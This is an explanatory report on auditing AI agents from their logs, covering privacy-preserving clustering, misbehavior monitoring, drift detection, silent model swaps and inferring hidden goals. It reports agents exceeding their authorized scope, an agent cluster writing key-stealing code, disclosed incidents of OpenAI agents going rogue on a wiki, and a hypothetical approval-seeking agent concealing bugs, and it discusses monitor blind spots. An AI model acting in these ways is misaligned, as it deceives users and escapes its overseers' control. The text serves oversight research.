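1. The model that summarizes a conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

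To test the clustering, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 chats in several languages from a known set of categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can identify the subject of a chat when the subject is clear, but not whether it can identify how a model behaved.

The real data were one million conversations from individual users of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of them, and conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care more often than usual. No independent count exists to check these figures against. Anthropic also discovered in the data a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, and banned it. The accounts' coordination was not visible in any single conversation.

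The second privacy step could hide rare problems from an auditor. If an agent did something alarming for only a handful of customers, Clio would probably drop the cluster containing those cases or merge it into a larger one.

### Tool calls and coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) extends this approach from chats to agents. It draws on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, and on sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The tool calls come from thousands of deployments, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so the sample can't be used to learn a state machine. The Claude Code sessions are complete, but they cover only one product, which people use mostly for programming.

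Claude labeled each tool call. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had some human involvement. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' data, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. The labels were nearly always right when they indicated no human involvement, but some indicated a human where there was none, so the true share with a human involved is probably below 73%. The sample also gives more weight to long runs, because an agent that makes 200 calls is 100 times as likely to appear as one that makes two.

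Claude also rated each call's risk from 1 to 10. The cluster with the highest average, 6.0, contained code for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests, but it cannot tell a test from a real theft by looking at the call. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place.

In Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase may reflect changes in the users as well as in the agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about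 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the user base was growing rapidly and becoming more varied.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to learn whether those without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex work.

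### Outside researchers and the wording of questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations or coding sessions. The researchers received only the names, descriptions and sizes of categories. Anthropic could object to their write-ups on grounds such as privacy or accuracy, but not because a finding was unflattering.

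The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is a better check than most studies of deployed agents have, but the two would still be correlated if Claude consistently guessed twice the true time.

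The results can change with the wording of a question, and nobody can read the conversations to catch a mistake. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions from the results because it was probably misworded.

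Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the clusters can overstate problems. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Suppose an agent made a real mistake in 20 of 1,000 sessions. Asking what the agent did wrong in each session would still produce 1,000 answers, unless "nothing" was an option. The instructions for naming clusters also favor clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy".

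Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a conversation that covers several topics is assigned to only one cluster. The appendix therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for showing what each category contains. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to topics. The original Clio study did not validate accuracy on questions about a model's behavior, which are the ones an auditor would ask.

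### What a summary can reveal

Cluster summaries let outsiders learn from logs they aren't allowed to read, but a careless summary can reveal private details about the people in those logs. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. This was close to a worst case, since Clio instructs its models to leave such details out.

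Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that looked like contact details or planted strings. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. This result overstates how well the filter protects privacy, because it was designed to recognize the planted strings. It would miss a summary that identified a person by description.

Clio's privacy protections have had mixed results in tests. Before Anthropic released the data from its pilot, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters. The team failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries from a local copy of Clio could expose the medical history in up to 65% of targeted synthetic chats. They argue that the Imperial audit did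 not rule out this kind of risk.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replace instructions to a language model with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two logs, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

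With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an output that had a 10% chance without someone's conversation in the log has at most a 27% chance with it. A reader can therefore learn little from the output about whether the conversation was in the log.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at three steps. It adds noise when it computes the cluster centers and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three steps. The noise occasionally raises an empty cluster's count enough for Urania to keep it, and Urania then summarizes the cluster from random keywords.

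The same inequality limits what an auditor can find. Suppose a private method with ε = 1 mistakenly reports a certain misbehavior 1% of the time when no trace contains it. If exactly one trace does contain it, the method can report it at most about 2.7% of the time, so an auditor looking for a single dangerous run needs access to the log itself.

### Clustering every step: Taxi

A company that studies its own agents can skip most of these protections. *Taxi* is a technical report by the company Rival Research about its own system. Taxi computes an embedding for each step once, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and uses a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample. Many other tools have a language model read every trace, which becomes expensive in production. Taxi also keeps the full text in a database, so an engineer can count how often a particular error message appears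 without using a language model.

The report describes five problems that users found in production through clusters:

| What the cluster contained | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| Searches that returned nothing | A tool treated valid search patterns as if they had no matches |
| Steps outside the task's stated scope | The agent investigated targets it had no authorization to examine |
| The same infrastructure fact, looked up again and again | Every run rediscovered information that never changed |
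| A missing tool, several retries, then giving up | Nobody had installed the tool in the agent's environment |
| Nearly identical login failures | One revoked credential was causing failures in many unrelated runs |

Many of the affected runs still completed their tasks, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem. When the faulty search tool returned a false result, for example, the agent accepted it, tried something else and often finished the task. The fault stood out only because there were so many nearly identical failures.

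Three of the five problems were faults in the agent's tools or environment. The clearest failure of the agent's own policy was when it exceeded its scope. That cluster was informative because the task had a stated boundary to compare the steps with.

Rival Research calls these cases anecdotal. It does not report how many runs each one affected or how many other clusters turned out to be harmless, so the cases show that the method can find real faults but not how reliably it does so. Taxi has a sensible way to follow up on a confirmed fault. An engineer writes an automatic check for the fault and lists past runs that should fail it. If the check does not flag those runs, Taxi reports that the check is broken.

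The report also applies Taxi to a benchmark, where the results are easier to verify. Four agents reviewed 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software and decided which were real. All four were wrong about the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single software project, and the code in question looked vulnerable, so the benchmark's answer key may be wrong in some cases.

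Agents that reviewed the same warning investigated it in nearly the same way even when they reached opposite verdicts, which is worrying for anyone who wants to judge agents by their actions. On a similarity scale where unrelated runs scored 0.23, two agents working on the same warning averaged 0.58. Pairs that disagreed were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. The agents that disagreed had judged the evidence differently, which a diagram of their steps would not show.

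### Process graphs and unintended variation

Process mining keeps the order of events that clustering discards. It starts from an event log, a table in which each row gives the run, the activity and the time. The simplest result is the directly-follows graph, which last-action merging also produces. The heuristics miner, a widely used algorithm, draws an arrow only where the evidence for an order is strong enough, and it judges this by comparing both orders. If |a > b| is the number of times that b came directly after a, the strength of the arrow from a to b is

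(|a > b| − |b > a|) / (|a > b| + |b > a| + 1)

Suppose a test followed an edit 90 times and an edit followed a test 5 times. The arrow from edit to test then has a strength of 85/96, or 0.89. If each order had occurred 45 times, the strength would be zero, and the miner would conclude that the order doesn't matter. The 1 in the denominator keeps a pair that occurred only once at 0.5. (Short loops, such as alternating between search and edit, need a separate formula because both orders are common.)

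*Agentic AI Process Observability*, by Fournier and colleagues at IBM, applied this method to a toy calculator rather than a deployed system. One agent breaks up the formula, another calculates, and a manager is supposed to delegate the work. The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, so the task could not explain differences between the runs.

The graphs showed two unexpected behaviors. In some runs, the calculating agent used the tool for parentheses even though the formula had none, because the language model had added some. In most runs, the manager did arithmetic it should have delegated.

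Fournier and colleagues distinguish variation that the developer's instructions call for from variation that arises where the instructions leave something open. To tell the two apart, they gave a language model the instructions and a rule describing one branch in the graph: after a division, either the calculating agent or the manager performs the addition. The model matched this rule to an instruction about the order of operations and classified the branch as intended, though its answer included the caveat that the instruction does not mention the agents. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the instructions leave open which agent should do the addition, and that the developer needs to look at this.

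They then confirmed the cause by changing the instructions. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools reduced the problem but did not end it. After they also tightened the wording of the task and the manager's role, only the calculating agent used the tools. Few studies of real logs include such an experiment. In a deployed system, the same input seldom occurs 290 times, so an analyst would first have to separate differences between tasks from differences in the agent's choices.

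### Searching for misbehavior, and the cases nobody finds

OpenAI monitors the logs of its internal coding agents for misbehavior. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of traces over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

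OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with incidents that employees had reported separately, and the monitor had flagged all of them. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, a monitor that misses 14% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so both they and the monitor could miss subtle deviations.

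OpenAI also replayed a small set of past situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is one of the few tests on deployment data with a known answer, but it measures only how well the safeguards handle kinds of misbehavior that someone had already found.

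If the alerts are correct, their number is therefore a lower limit on the number of detectable problems. The share of incidents that a monitor catches cannot be determined from the log alone, so 1,000 correct alerts could mean 2,000 incidents if it catches half of them, or 20,000 if it catches one in twenty.

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders see only the cases that OpenAI has found and chosen to describe, and they don't have the logs they would need to look for others.

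Agents sometimes leave records that their developers do not control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers used its edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. After they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and said it had not disclosed it publicly. The edit history preserves what the agents posted, but not the instructions they had received or the steps that led them to the wiki.

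## Detecting drift by comparing logs over time

A behavioral model learned from an old log may stop fitting once the language model, the harness or the users' tasks change. To detect such drift, an analyst learns a behavioral model from a baseline period, freezes it and checks how well it describes newer traces.

### Surprise and transition rates

One way to detect drift is to check whether the average surprisal of new traces has risen. In the coding agent's Markov chain, an edit leads to a test with probability 1/2, another search with probability 1/4 and a submission with probability 1/4, so the average surprisal after an edit is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

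Suppose the agent stops going back to search and submits in those cases instead. Tests and submissions now each follow half of its edits, so the average surprisal is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2, which is still 1.5 bits. Yet the share of runs that end without a test has risen from a third to a half. The average didn't change because surprisal depends only on how likely each action is under the baseline model, and the agent replaced one action with another that was equally likely.

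Process mining has similar detectors. *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama, 2019) learns a process model, checks whether traces still conform to it, and tests this approach on 68 synthetic logs with sudden changes. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) looks for behavior that is absent from a moving window of recent events, then runs a statistical test before reporting drift. This method would also miss the coding agent's change, because it introduced no new pair of actions.

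Testing the transition rates directly avoids this problem. Suppose the agent ran tests after 300 of 500 edits in one month and after 250 of 500 in the next. The rates are p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, and the pooled rate p is 0.55. Then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.10 / 0.0315 ≈ 3.2

If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

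This calculation treats the 500 edits as independent, but edits in the same run tend to be alike. If each run has five edits and the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large and z falls to about 2.1. Resampling whole runs instead of single edits accounts for this correlation.

### The same policy with different tasks

Even a reliable difference in rates does not show that the policy changed. Suppose the agent always tests after 80% of its edits for bug fixes and 40% of its edits for feature requests. Only the mix of work differs between the two months:

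| Month | Bug fixes | Feature requests | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 of 250 (80%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Second | 100 of 125 (80%) | 150 of 375 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The totals are the same as those that gave z ≈ 3.2. A changing mix can also hide real drift. If the agent tested less often on both kinds of work, after 70% of bug-fix edits and 30% of other edits, while bug fixes rose to three quarters of its edits, the overall rate would be 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as in the first month.

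In general, the overall rate is

r = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where wₖ is the share of edits that come from task type k and rₖ is the testing rate for that type. Drift is a change in the rₖ, so an analyst has to either hold the wₖ constant or look at each rₖ separately.

The mix of tasks stays constant if the agent is given the same tasks every month, in a restored copy of the same environment. Software developers call this regression testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that without it, developers find out what a provider's update did only after it has affected their product. However, the repeated tasks cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

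Comparing within task types uses the ordinary log, so it needs no extra runs. It depends on good task labels, and it still fails if the tasks within a type become harder. It also leaves less data for each comparison. The second month has only 125 edits for bug fixes, too few to detect a small change.

Neither remedy separates the effects of the language model from those of its harness. If both changed between the two months, an analyst has to run the old model in the new harness, or the new model in the old harness, to find out which change affected the agent's behavior.

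Standard definitions of drift are broader. *CONDA-PM* (2020), a review of drift analysis in process mining, quotes one that covers any point at which recent executions differ significantly from older ones. The changed mix in the table meets this definition, so a process-mining detector that reported drift there would be working as intended.

### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

In the best-known comparison over time, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

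On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. These repeat runs help show how much of the 27% was randomness.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, the models were guessing in both months, and only their usual guess had changed.

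The revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, partly answers this. A model that always says "prime" would score 50%, and the March version scored 84.0%, so it must have recognized many composites. The two results probably differ because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The apparent size of the drift depended on which questions the researchers chose to repeat.

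The measured drift also depended on the definition of success. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%.

One task used an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the agent's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March run, the model found the right answer but wrote it in a format the harness could not read, so the run ended in an error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's format matching the harness better.

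The programmer Simon Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, and thought users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem. Two snapshots three months apart can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed that by recording ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month and, for some questions, every day.

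### Detecting a silent change of model

Chen and colleagues could select a dated version of each model, but often the name stays the same while the system behind it changes. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat through several versions of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one in its safety evaluation. Only two listed which dated version each general name currently pointed to.

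OpenAI's interface returns a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months and found that no name kept a stable code, not even names with a fixed date. They count hardware and serving software as part of the configuration, so many of these changes may have had no effect a user would notice.

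Outsiders can test for a change by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the service under test. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If s is the average count, the distance between the reference P and the service Q is

D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2s(P, Q)

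Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 15. Then D = 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To test whether chance could produce a D this large, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates D.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta released. *You've Changed* (2025) takes a related approach and compares the distributions of linguistic features in the text.

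*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper test. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, and either may appear. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers find such prompts by trying random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different tokens. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference, then later take three more samples to compare with it.

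With five of these prompts, the test detected a single additional training step with an AUROC of 0.87. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

A broken tie shows that something changed but not whether the agent still tests its work. Such a test is best used as a cheap alarm for when to repeat the fixed tasks. It also can't run on a stored log, because it sends its own prompts.

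#### Measuring a change in behavior

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures behavior directly and reports the smallest change it can detect. The smallest drift that a standard test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For the coding agent, with 500 edits a month and a standard error of 0.0315, this is about 9 percentage points. Detecting a two-point drop would take roughly 9,700 edits in each month.

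Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked 30 questions on a different subject, each in six wordings, to test whether the model would decline resources or access that its task didn't require. In one copy, three quarters of the training answers were harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, this copy was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often.

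A monthly test with reasoning on would have missed this change. If an operator later turned reasoning off to save money, the log would show a sudden shift even though the model's weights had not changed. Operators should therefore log the reasoning setting and run the fixed tasks under every setting they might use.

### Moving away from a goal during one run

Researchers use the term "goal drift" when an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it received at the start, which can happen within a single run. The policy π(uₜ | hₜ) may stay the same throughout the run while the history hₜ grows, and a new run starts without that history. Comparing one month's log with the next would therefore show no change unless runs had become longer or their contents had changed.

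In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with one goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions. They then used news articles and emails to pressure the models toward a conflicting goal, such as profit. The drift score is the share of the available budget invested in stocks that served the original goal in a baseline run without pressure, minus the same share in a run with pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

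When the original goal was profit and the prompt simply stated that goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They were considerably lower with an instruction to ignore everything else. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its instructions almost perfectly even after 64.

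Agents failed to sell the wrong stocks more often than they bought new ones. An agent that does nothing adds no event to the log, so a state machine of purchases and sales could look fine while the portfolio stayed wrong. To detect this kind of drift, the log has to record the state of the environment, here the agent's holdings, as well as the agent's actions.

The length of the history alone doesn't explain the results. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of equal length, the agents mostly drifted much less. The researchers suspect that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

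A follow-up paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift in 30 steps under the original pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction or failed to correct it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests. The takeover experiment used a single GPT-4o mini run, so another history might give different results. Log analysts therefore need traces that show which model produced each step, because one agent's drift can begin in another agent's work.

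An analyst could look for goal drift in an ordinary log by comparing a Markov chain learned from the early steps of runs with one learned from the late steps. The task mix can distort this comparison too. Only long tasks reach step 200, and these are often harder, so late steps differ from early ones even if the agent never drifts. Arike and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each run with a baseline run under the same random seed.

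A modest decline in the average across runs may come from a few runs that failed badly, so it is better to look at the distribution over runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents operate a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs of capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered.

A departure from the original plan is not always a failure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criterion for separating goal drift from sensible adaptation to new information. Drift is easier to judge against a clear boundary, such as an agent's permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines the first step at which an agent exceeded its permissions in each of 600 runs. A panel of three language models judged that 97.4% of these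 steps served the task. In a related annotation of why the failures happened, the judges' agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.085), so the logs showed where an agent exceeded its permissions much more clearly than why.

### Identifying the model from its repairs

If a provider secretly replaces the model inside an agent, the change may show up in how the agent handles errors. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses this to identify which model an agent runs on, by having the agent copy an awkward string, such as one with an invisible character, into the argument of a tool call. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some copy the string correctly and others produce a call that the tool rejects. The agent sees the error and tries to repair the call.

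For each candidate model M, the researchers learn a Markov chain of repairs. If E is the outcome of the first call and r₁, r₂, … are the repairs, the probability of a trace is

P(E | M) · P(r₁ | E, M) · ∏ₜ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁, E, M)

with the product starting at t = 2. AgentTrace picks the model that makes the observed traces most probable, after an adjustment that keeps long traces from dominating. Suppose that after a formatting error model A rewrites the character in a safe form 70% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. One such repair favors A by 3.5 to 1, and three in separate traces favor it by about 43 to 1.

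The test had six candidates: GPT-4o, two Llama models, two Qwen models and a Mistral model. All except GPT-4o had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. These are the shares of correct identifications, with 50 strings per attempt:

| What the classifier used | All six models | The two Llama models | The two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the first call | 66.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Outcome and order of repairs | 96.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |

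Counting the repairs without regard to order gave 77.0% on all six. With order included, ten strings were enough for 92.8%.

These results come from strings designed to cause trouble, so they don't show that an analyst could identify a model from a passive log. AgentTrace also has to choose among known candidates, and the harness was the same in every test. A harness that cleaned up the strings or ended the session at the first error would remove much of the signal.

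#### Why one state machine can still fit several models

Different levels of abstraction could explain why this result appears to conflict with the finding by Cho and colleagues that one state machine per company could replay the customer-service traces of four different models. Suppose model A shortens a rejected argument in 70% of cases and rewrites it in 30%, while model B does the opposite. If the alphabet labels both actions "retry", both models produce the sequence "call, error, retry", and we can't distinguish them from labeled traces, however many we collect.

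This holds for any abstraction f. If P_A and P_B are the distributions of raw traces from the two models, then

D(f(P_A), f(P_B)) ≤ D(P_A, P_B)

where D is relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily samples reveal which distribution they came from. Merging labels can reduce the difference between two models but never increase it. The table above shows this happening: when the classifier loses the repairs and keeps only the first outcome, it can no longer distinguish the two Llama models at all.

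Abstraction is probably only part of the explanation. Replay checks only whether a transition exists, while AgentTrace also uses its probability. The customer-service traces came from ordinary tasks, which give models less opportunity to fail in distinctive ways. A direct test would keep the tool arguments and errors in the customer-service traces and check whether the four models become easy to tell apart.

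A detailed alphabet can reveal the replacement of a model that a coarse one might miss entirely, but it has many more transitions to test.

### False alarms, slow change and outdated categories

The state machine for SWE-agent has 51 transitions. If an analyst checks each one for change at the 5% significance level, an unchanged agent will produce two or three false alarms on average each time its logs are compared. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or 93%, if the checks are independent. The simplest correction divides 5% by 51, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. The drop from 300 tests to 250, which has a p-value of 0.15%, would then no longer count as significant if it were one of 51 changes being checked.

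Combining all the measurements into one score avoids the correction for multiple tests but can hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. A better approach is to choose a few important transitions in advance, such as submitting without a test, and treat alarms on the rest as tentative until they are checked on new data.

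Repeating a test every week adds another chance of a false alarm each time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm, however often the analyst checks. It also has a tolerance, so changes too small to matter do not set off the alarm.

An analyst can measure the false-alarm rate by comparing an agent with itself. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, drawing two samples from each. The test for self-interest gave false alarms for two of the 40, as expected at the 5% level. An analyst who has only a log can randomly split the runs from the baseline month and compare the two groups, as with Hodoscope's maps.

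Slow change causes the opposite problem. Suppose the coding agent's testing rate falls by one percentage point a month, from 60% to 48% over a year. With 500 edits a month, each comparison with the previous month gives a z of only about 0.3, so the alarm never goes off. Comparing the last month with the first gives a z of 3.8. Detecting slow drift therefore needs a fixed baseline, although after a year the agent's behavior will also differ from that baseline for legitimate reasons, such as new tools. Comparing each month with both the original baseline and the previous month helps separate sudden changes from gradual ones. Process miners have developed separate methods for gradual change, including the one in *Gradual Drift Detection in Process Models Using Conformance Metrics* (2022).

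Categories can also go out of date. Suppose developers give the coding agent a new tool that runs the tests, and the old labeling rules file its calls under "other". If the agent uses the new tool after 50 edits, the number of labeled tests drops from 300 to 250 even though the agent tests as often as before. Fixed versions of a taxonomy, such as those in Taxi, keep the labels comparable from month to month, but they lack categories for new behavior. A growing share of "other" suggests that the categories need revision. After revising them, the analyst also has to relabel the baseline.

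A language model that judges which labels to assign may change without notice. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors mostly cancel out in a comparison if the judge makes the same errors before and after. To check for such a change, an analyst can relabel the same sample of old traces each month. If the labels shift by more than the usual variation between repeated labelings, the judge has changed.

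## Whether logs can reveal a hidden goal

Comparing logs over time can show that an agent has changed, but an agent that has pursued a hidden goal since its first recorded run may never change. The auditor also lacks a stated goal to measure the agent against, which the studies of goal drift had. The auditor can still ask what the agent does, what goal would explain it, and what the agent would do in situations that the log doesn't contain.

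State machines, fitted programs and clusters describe what the agent does. Someone who fears a hidden goal usually cares more about what the agent would do in situations that haven't happened yet, and hopes to predict that from the goal. But many goals can explain the same log and still lead to different actions later.

### Two agents with the same log

Two versions of the coding agent could have different goals. The helper's goal is to make the user's software work, and the approval seeker's goal is to get the user to accept its work. As long as users accept work if and only if it functions, both agents have the same reason to search, edit, test and submit, so they produce the same log.

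The helper's and the approval seeker's aims conflict when the agent notices a bug that the tests miss, because reporting it serves the user but may lose the user's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helper reports such bugs 90% of the time and the approval seeker 20% of the time. Each reported bug then favors the helper by 4.5 to 1, and five in a row favor it by about 1,800 to 1. Runs in which the aims don't conflict favor neither, even if there are ten thousand of them.

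The auditor also has to recognize the conflict, which requires a trace containing the output that showed the bug. Even then, an agent that was only trying to help might not have mentioned the bug because it thought the bug was harmless. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, and the log records neither directly.

### Inferring a reward from actions

The standard method for inferring goals from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a given reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that finding a reward that lets us imitate the agent is often not enough. To predict what the agent will do in a changed environment, we may need the specific reward it pursues.

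Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by taking action a. The agent maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because it makes all actions equally good.

Less trivial alternatives are just as hard to exclude. Give each state any number Φ(s), with zero for states where the run ends, and define a new reward

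R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms are (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 and called the change "potential shaping".

Suppose the coding agent has just made an edit, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the state "tested" and 0 for all others:

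| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests after the edit | 0 | 4.5 |
| Submit after testing | 10 | 5 |
| Submit without testing | 6 | 6 |
| Total for testing, then submitting | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Total for submitting at once | 6 | 6 |

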